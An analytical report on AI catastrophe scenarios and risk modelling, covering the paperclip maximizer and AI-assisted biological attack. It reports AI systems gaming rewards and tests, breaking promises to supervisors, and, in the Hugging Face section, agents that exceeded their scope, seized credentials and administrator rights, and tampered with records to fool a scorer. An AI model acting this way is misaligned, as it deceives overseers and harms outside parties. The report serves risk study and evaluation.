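# Single-pathway catastrophe scenarios in AI risk analysis: how they are used, tested and combined

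## What a single-pathway scenario is and what it can be used for

A single-pathway scenario describes a catastrophe that runs from cause to harm through one main mechanism. Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on such scenarios because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to study. In the best-known examples, an AI system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly, a chatbot helps a small group make a biological weapon, or AI takes over AI research and progress becomes too fast for humans to oversee. Researchers design experiments around these scenarios, governments and companies use them to decide what to guard against, and campaigners use them to win attention. A scenario that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another, and combining several scenarios into one estimate raises separate difficulties.

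A short example comes from the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides. Shah's name for it is "bad generalization". Cut into steps, it runs as follows:

1. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks develop general skills, until one of them amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for Shah means simply a powerful AI system.
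2. Something about the world changes, for example because of a pandemic.
3. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt to the change.
4. It goes on having large effects, but it no longer does what people want.
5. An existential catastrophe follows: human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

A pathway is an ordered series of causal steps like these, leading from a source of danger to a harm. Writing out the steps shows where the story lacks detail. Shah, for example, gives no mechanism for getting from the fourth step to the fifth. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) expect a well-formed scenario to name the initial hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm. By that standard, the bad generalization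 scenario is a sketch, but it is detailed enough to argue about step by step.

### Threat models and forecasts

A threat model is a systematic account of how AI could lead to catastrophe through a particular mechanism. On the forum LessWrong, the term covers any story of how a risk plays out, while Touzet and colleagues mostly keep "threat modeling" for cases where an adversary intends harm.

Shah's version consists of a development model of how people come to build AGI and a "risk model" of how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. In the example, the first step is the development model and the other four make up the risk model.

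Separating how AGI gets built from how it causes harm is useful because many threat models cover only one of the two. A utility maximizer, such as the famous paperclip maximizer, is an agent that always picks the action scoring highest on some fixed measure. It would plan to survive and to gain power and resources, so Shah can list remedies, such as building agents that optimize only mildly. But without an account of how one would be built, Shah cannot judge how likely one is. Shah finds both language models and systems that learn by trial and reward plausible as routes to AGI, but cannot name a remedy without an account of what would go wrong. Shah also insists that both parts of a threat model use the same notion of AGI. Otherwise an analyst could argue that a modest system is likely to arrive and then reason about the dangers of a much stronger one.

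The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Every threat model rests on claims about the future, and Bales distinguishes models whose author argues for those claims from conditional ones, whose author assumes them. This difference matters when criticizing a model. Bales's own model describes several harms that make one another worse, and is conditional on no single actor coming to dominate the world, change staying slow enough for people to follow, and nobody building AI agents with insatiable goals.

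An analyst who presents a conditional threat model claims only that certain outcomes could follow from its assumptions, whereas a forecaster claims that something will happen or estimates how probable it is. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that the assumptions hold at 30%, and the chance of catastrophe if they do at 20% (these numbers are invented, as Bales gives none). There is then a 6% chance that the assumptions hold and catastrophe follows, but the analyst has not estimated the risk in the 70% of futures where the assumptions fail. Pointing out that the future will probably look different is therefore a weak objection to a conditional threat model. A critic does better to show that the assumptions are too unlikely to be worth studying, or that catastrophe would not follow even if they held. Bales compares the exercise with NASA's planning for space missions, where engineers study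 failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention without trying to prove that any of them will occur.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Engineers had already worked out what a scenario leaves unsaid. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

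R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A scenario alone supplies only the first term, what can happen. Many AI scenarios also supply the third, the consequence, since they end in extinction or a stated number of deaths. Kaplan and Garrick call a scenario with a consequence but no likelihood a hazard. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner. An AI scenario that gives no likelihood likewise identifies a hazard but leaves the size of the risk unknown.

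Kaplan and Garrick also warned against reducing a triplet to probability times consequence. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both equal one expected death, yet few people would prepare for them in the same way. They preferred a curve that shows the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage.

A risk model is a set of scenarios with estimates of how likely each is and how much harm it would do. From here on, this report uses the term only in this sense, which is how engineers use it. Shah uses "risk model" to mean a causal story, which doesn't need numbers.

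### Two uses of a scenario

People can use a scenario without first estimating a probability. In hypothesis use, they derive claims from it that evidence could count against. In attention use, they draw on it to decide, or to influence, what others study, fund, regulate or prepare for. To tell the uses apart, it helps to ask whether the scenario implies something that someone could observe to be false, and whether a failed test would change anyone's priorities.

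Shah's third and fourth steps pass the first question. They imply that a system trained in one setting can stay competent in a changed one while pursuing something its developers did not want. An experimenter can test this by training a system, changing its surroundings and observing what it does. If such systems either kept to the intended goal or became incompetent, that would be evidence against the scenario. Nobody can run such a trial of the fifth step.

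*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to the second question because it reviews tests already done. It starts from threat models in which AI systems seek power and escape human control, and takes from them eight properties that would enable such an outcome, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of a system to copy itself to other machines. Three raters then judged whether each of 19 empirical studies measured the property it was supposed to measure, covered the whole of that property, and had results that would carry over to real use.

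Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", including goal misgeneralization, which is close to Shah's fourth step. Self-copying was rated "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted. Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". These labels grade the strength and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. No study scored high on transfer to real use. The newest systems studied dated from mid-2025, so the ratings, including the negative one, are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

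That is hypothesis use, but the recommendations Uuk and colleagues base on it are closer to attention use. They want continued investment in better tests, hold that the theoretical case for loss of control still stands, and advise regulators neither to dismiss the risk nor to divert resources from risks with firmer evidence. This is reasonable, since weak tests should not change priorities much in either direction, but it leaves open which result would lower the priority. If a scenario's defenders cannot name such a result, the scenario no longer works as a hypothesis, even if it once inspired experiments. One obstacle, as Uuk and colleagues note, is that a realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, no laboratory should release a system to test whether it can be recaptured.

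Some scenarios are explicitly meant only to direct attention. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) covers four classes of extreme risk: concentration of power, loss of control, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattack. Within each class, planners sort scenarios by yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, so three questions give eight scenarios. They choose scenarios for variety "rather than likelihood", and when several fit the same combination of answers, they take the more severe. They then rate a fixed list of government capabilities against every scenario. One possible decision rule selects capabilities that help in any future and never backfire, while another selects capabilities that insure against the worst case alone. No observation could refute one of these scenarios, because nobody claims that it will happen. The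 fair test is whether the set is varied enough that a capability useful in all its scenarios would also be useful in a crisis that none of them describes.

The research organisation Convergence Analysis defends a similar method, scenario planning, on the ground that forecasts of AI have been poor. In one tournament, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records argued about extinction risk for months without converging. Planners can instead compare strategies across several futures, such as a grid that combines early, late or no AGI with easy, middling or hard technical safety. But a strategy that works in some of these futures usually fails in others, so planners must eventually judge which futures are more likely in order to choose between strategies. Convergence Analysis therefore presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting and a way to find questions that forecasters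 should answer.

The same scenario often serves both uses. An account of an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, can give a laboratory a hypothesis to test and a legislature a reason to act. Problems arise when people assume that a scenario's credibility in one use carries over to the other, as when someone cites a planning exercise as a prediction.

### Why more detail can mislead

Scenarios persuade partly through detail, and here the mathematics and the psychology pull apart. Whenever two events A and B both happen, A happens. So the probability of both can never exceed the probability of A alone:

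P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

By the conjunction rule, each detail an author adds to a scenario either lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged, because it is one more thing that has to come true. This holds whether or not the events influence each other.

People often judge a specific scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) report asking 245 students in April 1982 about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood, although the second event is only one way the first could happen.

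Experts also judged a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave a 0.47% chance to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break.

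A further experiment points to the cause of the error. Of 115 students, 58% wrongly thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's age and an unrelated man's heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%, so the link between age and illness accounted for much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate of the cause and effect occurring together. Catastrophe scenarios consist of such causal links. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the lesson to futurists and invites readers to count the details in their favorite futurist's predictions.

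Tversky and Kahneman found that people who judge by scenarios consider an outcome reached through one chain of likely steps more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A reader can therefore overrate one vivid story of AI catastrophe and underrate the combined probability of all the less vivid ones, so it does not follow that AI catastrophe is less likely than people think. Tversky and Kahneman considered scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but misleading as the main tool for estimating it.

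Defenders of detailed scenarios reply that detail lets others check the assumptions. The claim that AI might go badly wrong is more probable than any specific story, but it is almost impossible to investigate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, that modeling a pathway is worthwhile even before anyone attaches numbers to it, because the work clarifies assumptions, shows where evidence is missing and identifies the steps on which everything else depends. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further and ask for narratives that describe causes, turning points and possible countermeasures in detail. They worry that many harms from AI are still unimagined, and nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has described. In their proposal, one group would write the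 narratives and a separate group would estimate likelihood and loss.

The reply is sound on checking but less so on probability. Having different people write a scenario and estimate its probability guards against an author's attachment to the story, but the analysts in Istanbul had not written the scenarios that misled them. A better safeguard would copy the design of the experiment by showing one group of estimators only the outcome and another group the full story. A higher figure from the second group would be a warning that the detail may have inflated the estimate. Some details are also more useful than others. If Shah's second step specified a strain of influenza and a year, the scenario would become less probable and no easier to test. If the first step specified what the training had covered, the scenario would also become less probable, but an experimenter would know what to build.

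### Combining steps and pathways

Suppose that each of the five steps in a scenario has a 50% chance of happening, given that the earlier steps have happened. These are conditional probabilities, so the probability of the whole pathway is their product, 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, or about 3.1%. The condition matters because if each step had a 50% chance when considered alone, the chance of all five happening could be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how the steps are correlated.

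If two more pathways could lead to the same catastrophe, each also with five steps at 50%, the chance that at least one of the three occurs depends on how the pathways are related.

| Relation between the three pathways | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 3 × 0.03125 | 9.4% |
| They are independent | 1 − (1 − 0.03125)³ | 9.1% |
| They share the first two steps and are otherwise independent | 0.25 × [1 − (1 − 0.125)³] | 8.3% |
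| They always occur together | 0.03125 | 3.1% |

Adding the pathways' probabilities works only in the first row, which is why Kaplan and Garrick wanted categories of scenario that do not overlap. In the third row, there is a 25% chance that both shared steps happen. If they do, each pathway has a 12.5% chance of completing its three remaining steps, and the chance that at least one of the three pathways is completed is about 33%. The overall probability is 25% of that, or about 8.3%.

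Sharing two steps lowers the total risk only slightly, from 9.1% to 8.3%, but it matters more once some steps have happened or been blocked. If the two shared steps happen, the chance of catastrophe rises from 8.3% to 33%. If the pathways are independent and the first two steps of one of them happen, the total rises from 9.1% to only about 18%. Blocking a shared step stops all three pathways, whereas blocking a step in one of three independent pathways still leaves a risk of about 6.2%.

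Engineers draw such structures as fault trees. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works back to its causes. An OR connection means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND connection means that all of them must occur. In the example, an OR joins the three pathways under the catastrophe and an AND joins the five steps within each pathway. An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from a first event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree handles shared steps correctly only if the analyst marks each one as the same event wherever it appears. If the analyst enters them as separate events in the example, the calculated probability of catastrophe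 is 9.1% instead of 8.3%.

Often the connection is looser than a shared step. A more capable AI model may raise the chance of many steps without guaranteeing any of them. Analysts represent this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI-enabled cyberattack whose success depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. Analysts can use new evidence about one variable to update the probabilities of the others. The number of estimates required grows quickly, since a variable with three yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it does not directly represent attackers and defenders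 who keep responding to each other.

Many modelers avoid this work by assuming independence. Jackson and colleagues regard the assumption as rarely justified, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. They also point out that the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten pairs for five quantities to forty-five for ten. Wrongly assuming independence can make an estimate too low or too high. If steps within a pathway tend to succeed together, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the probability of that pathway. But treating whole pathways as independent when they tend to occur together overestimates the chance of at least one occurring.

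All of these calculations leave out unmodelled pathways, the routes to catastrophe that no scenario in the model describes. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report suspected that many current methods yield only lower bounds on risk for this reason, although an overestimate for a vivid pathway can offset the omission. Kaplan and Garrick faced the same complaint about nuclear power and responded by adding an "other" category with its own probability. They based that probability on the fact that nothing in the category had happened so far. When reactors have similar designs, each year without such an event is some evidence that the risk is low. AI developers replace their systems within months, so one generation's record without such an event is much weaker evidence about the next.

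## The paperclip maximizer: a thought experiment turned into testable claims

The best-known single-pathway scenario about AI began as a brief illustration in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom considered how people might fail to give a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, the goal of serving humanity. Its builders might want it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing its goals and produce a machine whose top goal is making paperclips. The machine would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the end, it "starts transforming first all of Earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories (quoted in Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein’s paperclips*).

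Bostrom used the example to show that great intelligence need not come with human-like motives. A machine could understand that nobody wants a planet of paperclips and still keep making them. Since it might also become too powerful to stop, its builders would have to get its goals right at the start. Bostrom attached no probability to the story, so it is a hazard in Kaplan and Garrick's sense.

People still disagree about what the story means. LessWrong's wiki entry *paperclip maximizer* credits the first mention to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many readers took it as a story about an AI that is ordered to make paperclips and obeys too literally. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that people specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he intended to illustrate an inner alignment failure, in which people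 train an AI toward one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. In this version, nobody orders the AI to make paperclips, and they stand for whatever worthless thing it ends up valuing.

Nobody can test the whole story, but it rests on four claims that can be true or false separately.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A system pursues the objective that its training rewarded, not the one its developers intended | When the two objectives come apart, systems do what the developers intended, even when they expect no check |
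| High ability is compatible with almost any goal | Training for ability reliably pulls systems toward the same goals, or attempts to give a capable system an odd goal fail |
| Many goals make resources and continued operation useful | Capable agents with varied goals pass up extra resources, access or running time that would plainly help them |
| The pursuit has no limit | Agents that have reached their goal stop, even when more effort would make success slightly larger or more certain |

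### Pursuing what training rewarded

AI systems were pursuing the wrong objectives before chatbots existed. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well by doing something its designers did not want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI overview (Rogero, 2026), describes a simulated boat that circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing its race, and a digital claw that fooled a human judge by hovering in front of the ball it was supposed to grab. Both systems did what earned them points. Yudkowsky's version fits a different example, in which the reward was correct but the agent still learned the wrong thing. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right.

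The boat presumably found its trick by accident, but language models often cheat even when explicitly told not to. In 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, varied the wording of one task. Rogero reports that the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. Such counts depend on careful reading of the transcripts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that its methods for finding suspicious runs had a very high false-positive rate.

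A model that cheats may only have learned a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests. It is more serious if the model does whatever it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment to distinguish the two. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on this information,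 so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a copy of the late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so it did not learn to lie from them, but it became more honest when they led it to expect a reward for honesty.

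The researchers also checked whether later versions simply pay more attention to anything they read. They repeated the experiment with harmless coding-style choices on which the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law could differ. During training, the model became more likely to favor the grader over each of the other three, while its choices among those three changed much less. The researchers then applied the method to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. For a second, weaker cheater, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

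This is good evidence that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, can produce a system that pursues the score itself. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably.

Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan publishes a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of cheating by AI agents across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. A spread this wide counts against the idea that cheating is an unavoidable product of training. It doesn't show whether weaker models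 cheat more or less, and Rogero finds that studies on that question conflict.

Even the lowest figure could still be a concern. Gray Swan wants a rate very close to zero because agents meet chances to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work", according to the passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If each chance were independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in a hundred chances. A low rate is also ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks the grader's approval may do very well on a safety test because it can guess what the test rewards. Gray Swan's figures therefore don't show whether a model has lost the habit of cheating or recognizes when cheating will lower its score.

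The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim as a description of what reinforcement learning tends to do when nobody corrects for it, but not as a rule for every trained system.

### Combining high ability with any goal

Bostrom later named this claim the orthogonality thesis. It concerns what is possible, and no experiment can cover almost every goal, but researchers can try to give one capable model different goals.

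Højmark and colleagues did this on a small scale while validating their method. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, each copy followed the preferences of the party it was trained to please. When the grader and users wanted opposite styles, swapping their preferences shifted the grader-pleasing copy's choices by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers think this copy learned its goal least thoroughly and started from a model that already favored the grader.

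So one model could take on several goals, but some took hold more easily than others. This result is limited because all three goals involve pleasing somebody, and the researchers concede that their light training probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences. They also did not try to build a capable agent that cared only about something worthless.

Odd preferences can arise by accident, at least in a mild form. Rogero retells OpenAI's account of how several of its models became fixated on goblins in 2026. OpenAI had rewarded a "nerdy" personality, answers that mentioned goblins happened to score higher, and some of those answers were then used to train further models. The models remained highly capable while having a preference that nobody had chosen, which is how the trouble starts in Yudkowsky's version. However, a verbal habit is far from a goal that organizes everything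 a system does.

The any-goal claim is plausible, and no known result counts against it, but the direct evidence covers a narrow range of goals. The claim also matters less for risk than people sometimes suppose, because a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is making paperclips could be possible without being likely. The likelihood depends on what training produces, and the experiment with three copies suggests that earlier training influences the outcome.

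### Resources and continued operation

Whatever a machine's goal is, it can usually achieve more of it by staying in operation and having money, computers and access. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, explains why a machine with a harmless goal might resist its owners. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such intermediate goals. They built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks that cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, deception and pretending to be aligned.

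*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model through its training. The researchers chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released copies saved at many stages, and they gave all 76 tasks to 16 of these copies. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed an intermediate goal that nobody had requested.

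| Stage of training | Answers showing such a goal |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end. If reinforcement learning steadily taught models to seek survival and resources, the final figures should have been the highest. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers in mathematics or programming gives a model little reason to gather resources and may narrow its behavior to whatever solves the problem.

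There are reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped answers at 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), so a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have been cut off before it wrote anything incriminating. Finally, the benchmark tests what a model writes about an imagined situation, and some prompts invite it to misbehave. In one task, an AI organizing a climate conference learns that skeptics may disrupt it, and the prompt asks for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

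The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, offers evidence about how AI agents act. OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. It intended to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

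The agents broke into an outside company, apparently to find out how the test was scored. They had worked out the expected answers within hours, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to learn how to defeat that check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. METR found that stealing legitimate solutions was a lesser motive, and that agents that tampered with records of their own actions were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

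While pursuing a better score, the agents acquired login credentials, outside computing resources and administrator rights without being asked to, as instrumental convergence predicts. The evidence on continued operation is more mixed. Agents built tools to predict repeated restarts and limit the damage. But some also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others, and coordinating agents pressed those with little remaining budget to do the same. The agents treated staying in operation as useful when it helped the common project and gave it up otherwise, which can be explained without a separate drive to survive.

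It is harder to say whose goal the agents were serving. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have given it up. Over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. METR attributes the near-universal participation partly to the belief that the research would be broadly useful and partly to a general inclination to help peers. At least one agent declined because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong thread *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

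The incident is weaker evidence for convergence than its scale suggests. The claim is about agents with many different goals, but these agents all had much the same goal, to pass the test, so seven hundred of them are closer to a single case. They had also been assigned to hack software, so breaking into another system was close to what OpenAI had asked for. An internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent played the main part. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that it says are often unreliable.

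A model can also take harmful actions that look like means to a goal without having calculated that they serve one. Rogero cites research by Anthropic in which a model that had learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. The effect shrank when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. If the model had been deceiving people because deception served some further goal, permission to cheat should have made little difference.

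Philosophers have also questioned the argument. In two 2025 papers cited by Alparslan and colleagues, J. Dmitri Gallow argues that agents with different goals may naturally choose different means, and Rhys Southan and colleagues argue that the supposed drives may be more constrained than the usual accounts imply. The evidence so far fits a conditional version of the claim, that agents will acquire resources and access when those visibly help with their current task. Nobody has shown that a wide range of goals leads to the same behavior. To test this, an experiment would have to vary the goal and measure what the agents do rather than what they write.

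### Pursuit without limit

The paperclip scenario ends in catastrophe only if the machine never stops making paperclips. A machine that stopped after a million unwanted paperclips would be a nuisance. Of the scenario's claims, the claim that the machine would never stop has the least evidence.

The LessWrong post *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* argues that even a request for ten paperclips would end in a massacre, because nobody knows how to give an AI the values people want. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a more precise version of the argument. A machine can never be completely certain that it has made its ten paperclips, so if it cares only about the probability of success, it always has a reason to count them again and to acquire more resources for counting and guarding them. This follows for an agent that maximizes that probability and values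 nothing else, but the argument does not show whether training produces such agents, which is an empirical question.

In the Hugging Face attack, agents that already held the right answers kept escalating because they doubted that the answers would count, which resembles the paperclip maximizer's behavior. One agent, however, estimated that its answer was more than 90% likely to be accepted and abandoned a further scheme because the small extra gain did not justify the risk of failing its task. That decision does not show whether the agent was a maximizer or had a limited goal, since either would have stopped when the risk outweighed the gain. Only a safe step with almost no benefit would distinguish them, because a maximizer would still take it.

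No one has reported watching agents in that position. Many of the agents' runs ended together on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, while the agents were still looking for a general way to fool the scorer. Activity against Hugging Face dropped as runs ended and the attack failed to yield useful clues about the scorer. The drop shows the agents putting less effort into a method that wasn't working, but it doesn't show what they would do after succeeding. Ordinary benchmarks don't show this either, because a run normally ends when the agent submits its answer.

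Researchers could test directly, on a small scale, whether agents pursue a goal without limit. They could give agents a finite task in a sealed environment, confirm to them that they had completed it, and leave them running with unused budget and access. They could then vary how much further effort would increase the certainty of success. If agents regularly stopped, that would be evidence against unlimited pursuit in systems of that kind. If they kept collecting resources for ever smaller gains, the claim would have its first real support, although a sealed environment contains little worth taking, and extrapolating from it to a planet would still be a guess. Until somebody runs such a test, an analyst can assume that goals are insatiable or, like Bales, set that assumption aside, but cannot infer it from the evidence.

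### Whether the story misled its audience

Critics object that the paperclip story gave people a false picture of how AI would be built, because it suggests that a programmer writes down one goal and a machine carries it out to the letter. Developers instead train a language model on text and then reward some outputs over others, which produces a mixture of tendencies. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the wishes of graders, users and developers all had some influence, in proportions that changed with training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued high scores but also helped one another to their own detriment. None of this looks like the pursuit of a single top goal. Shah's complaint about utility maximizers also applies here, since the story leaves out how anyone would build one.

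Defenders can reply that the scenario's component claims do not depend on the image of a paperclip factory. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader without assuming paperclips or a single goal, and DeepMind researchers kept specification gaming and wrongly learned goals in their consensus threat model without the factory. This reply is convincing when the scenario is used to generate hypotheses. The objection is stronger when the scenario is used to direct attention, because someone who remembers only the factory will look for the danger in careless instructions, and METR's trial with different prompts suggests that careful instructions do not remove it.

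But evidence for one part of the story does not support the rest. The story ends in catastrophe only if a system has the wrong goal, has the ability and resources to overpower people, and never has enough. Joe Carlsmith makes this explicit in his argument about power-seeking AI by assigning a probability to each step and multiplying them. Someone who cites a cheating rate of 62.8% as evidence that AI will consume the planet has supported the first condition but is assuming that the system would never have enough.

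## AI-assisted biological attack: a scenario tested in laboratory trials

Very few people want to cause a pandemic, very few have the scientific skill to do it, and hardly anyone has both the desire and the skill. In the biological misuse scenario, AI supplies the skill to someone who already has the desire. The danger comes from that person, so the scenario doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Researchers can measure how much AI helps by giving it to one group, withholding it from another and comparing what the two achieve. The difference is called uplift.

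The scenario has also shaped policy. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposed that companies and governments commit in advance to rules of the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place." X might be the ability to guide someone with little training towards a biological weapon, and Y might be protections that stop the public from obtaining such guidance. People who disagree about whether the danger is close can still accept the rule, since it requires nothing until the capability appears. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar. Applying these rules requires tests to determine whether a model has reached X.

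### Which links the tests examine

The tests cover the middle of the pathway and leave both ends almost untouched.

| Link | What tests it |
|---|---|
| Someone wants to cause a pandemic | Nothing |
| An AI model has the relevant knowledge | Question-and-answer tests |
| A person with AI help can make a sound plan | Planning exercises |
| That person can acquire what the plan needs | Nothing beyond plans on paper |
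| That person can do the practical work | Laboratory trials with harmless stand-in tasks |
| The disease spreads and public health measures fail | Nothing |

Question-and-answer tests are the cheapest to run, and models do very well on them. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

No trial can test whether people intend to cause harm, so the evidence on intent comes from companies monitoring their own users. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. All of these users were working scientists, whereas the scenario involves novices, and Anthropic said it could not assert that they meant harm. Much of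 the same knowledge is used in vaccine research, so a suspicious question is weak evidence of intent.

### Planning exercises

The early trials tested planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of experts play malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. RAND reported that the models then available did not measurably change the risk.

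The exercise involved only 15 groups of three, as Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was on each team. With so few teams, one unusually able member could hide a real effect of AI or create the appearance of one.

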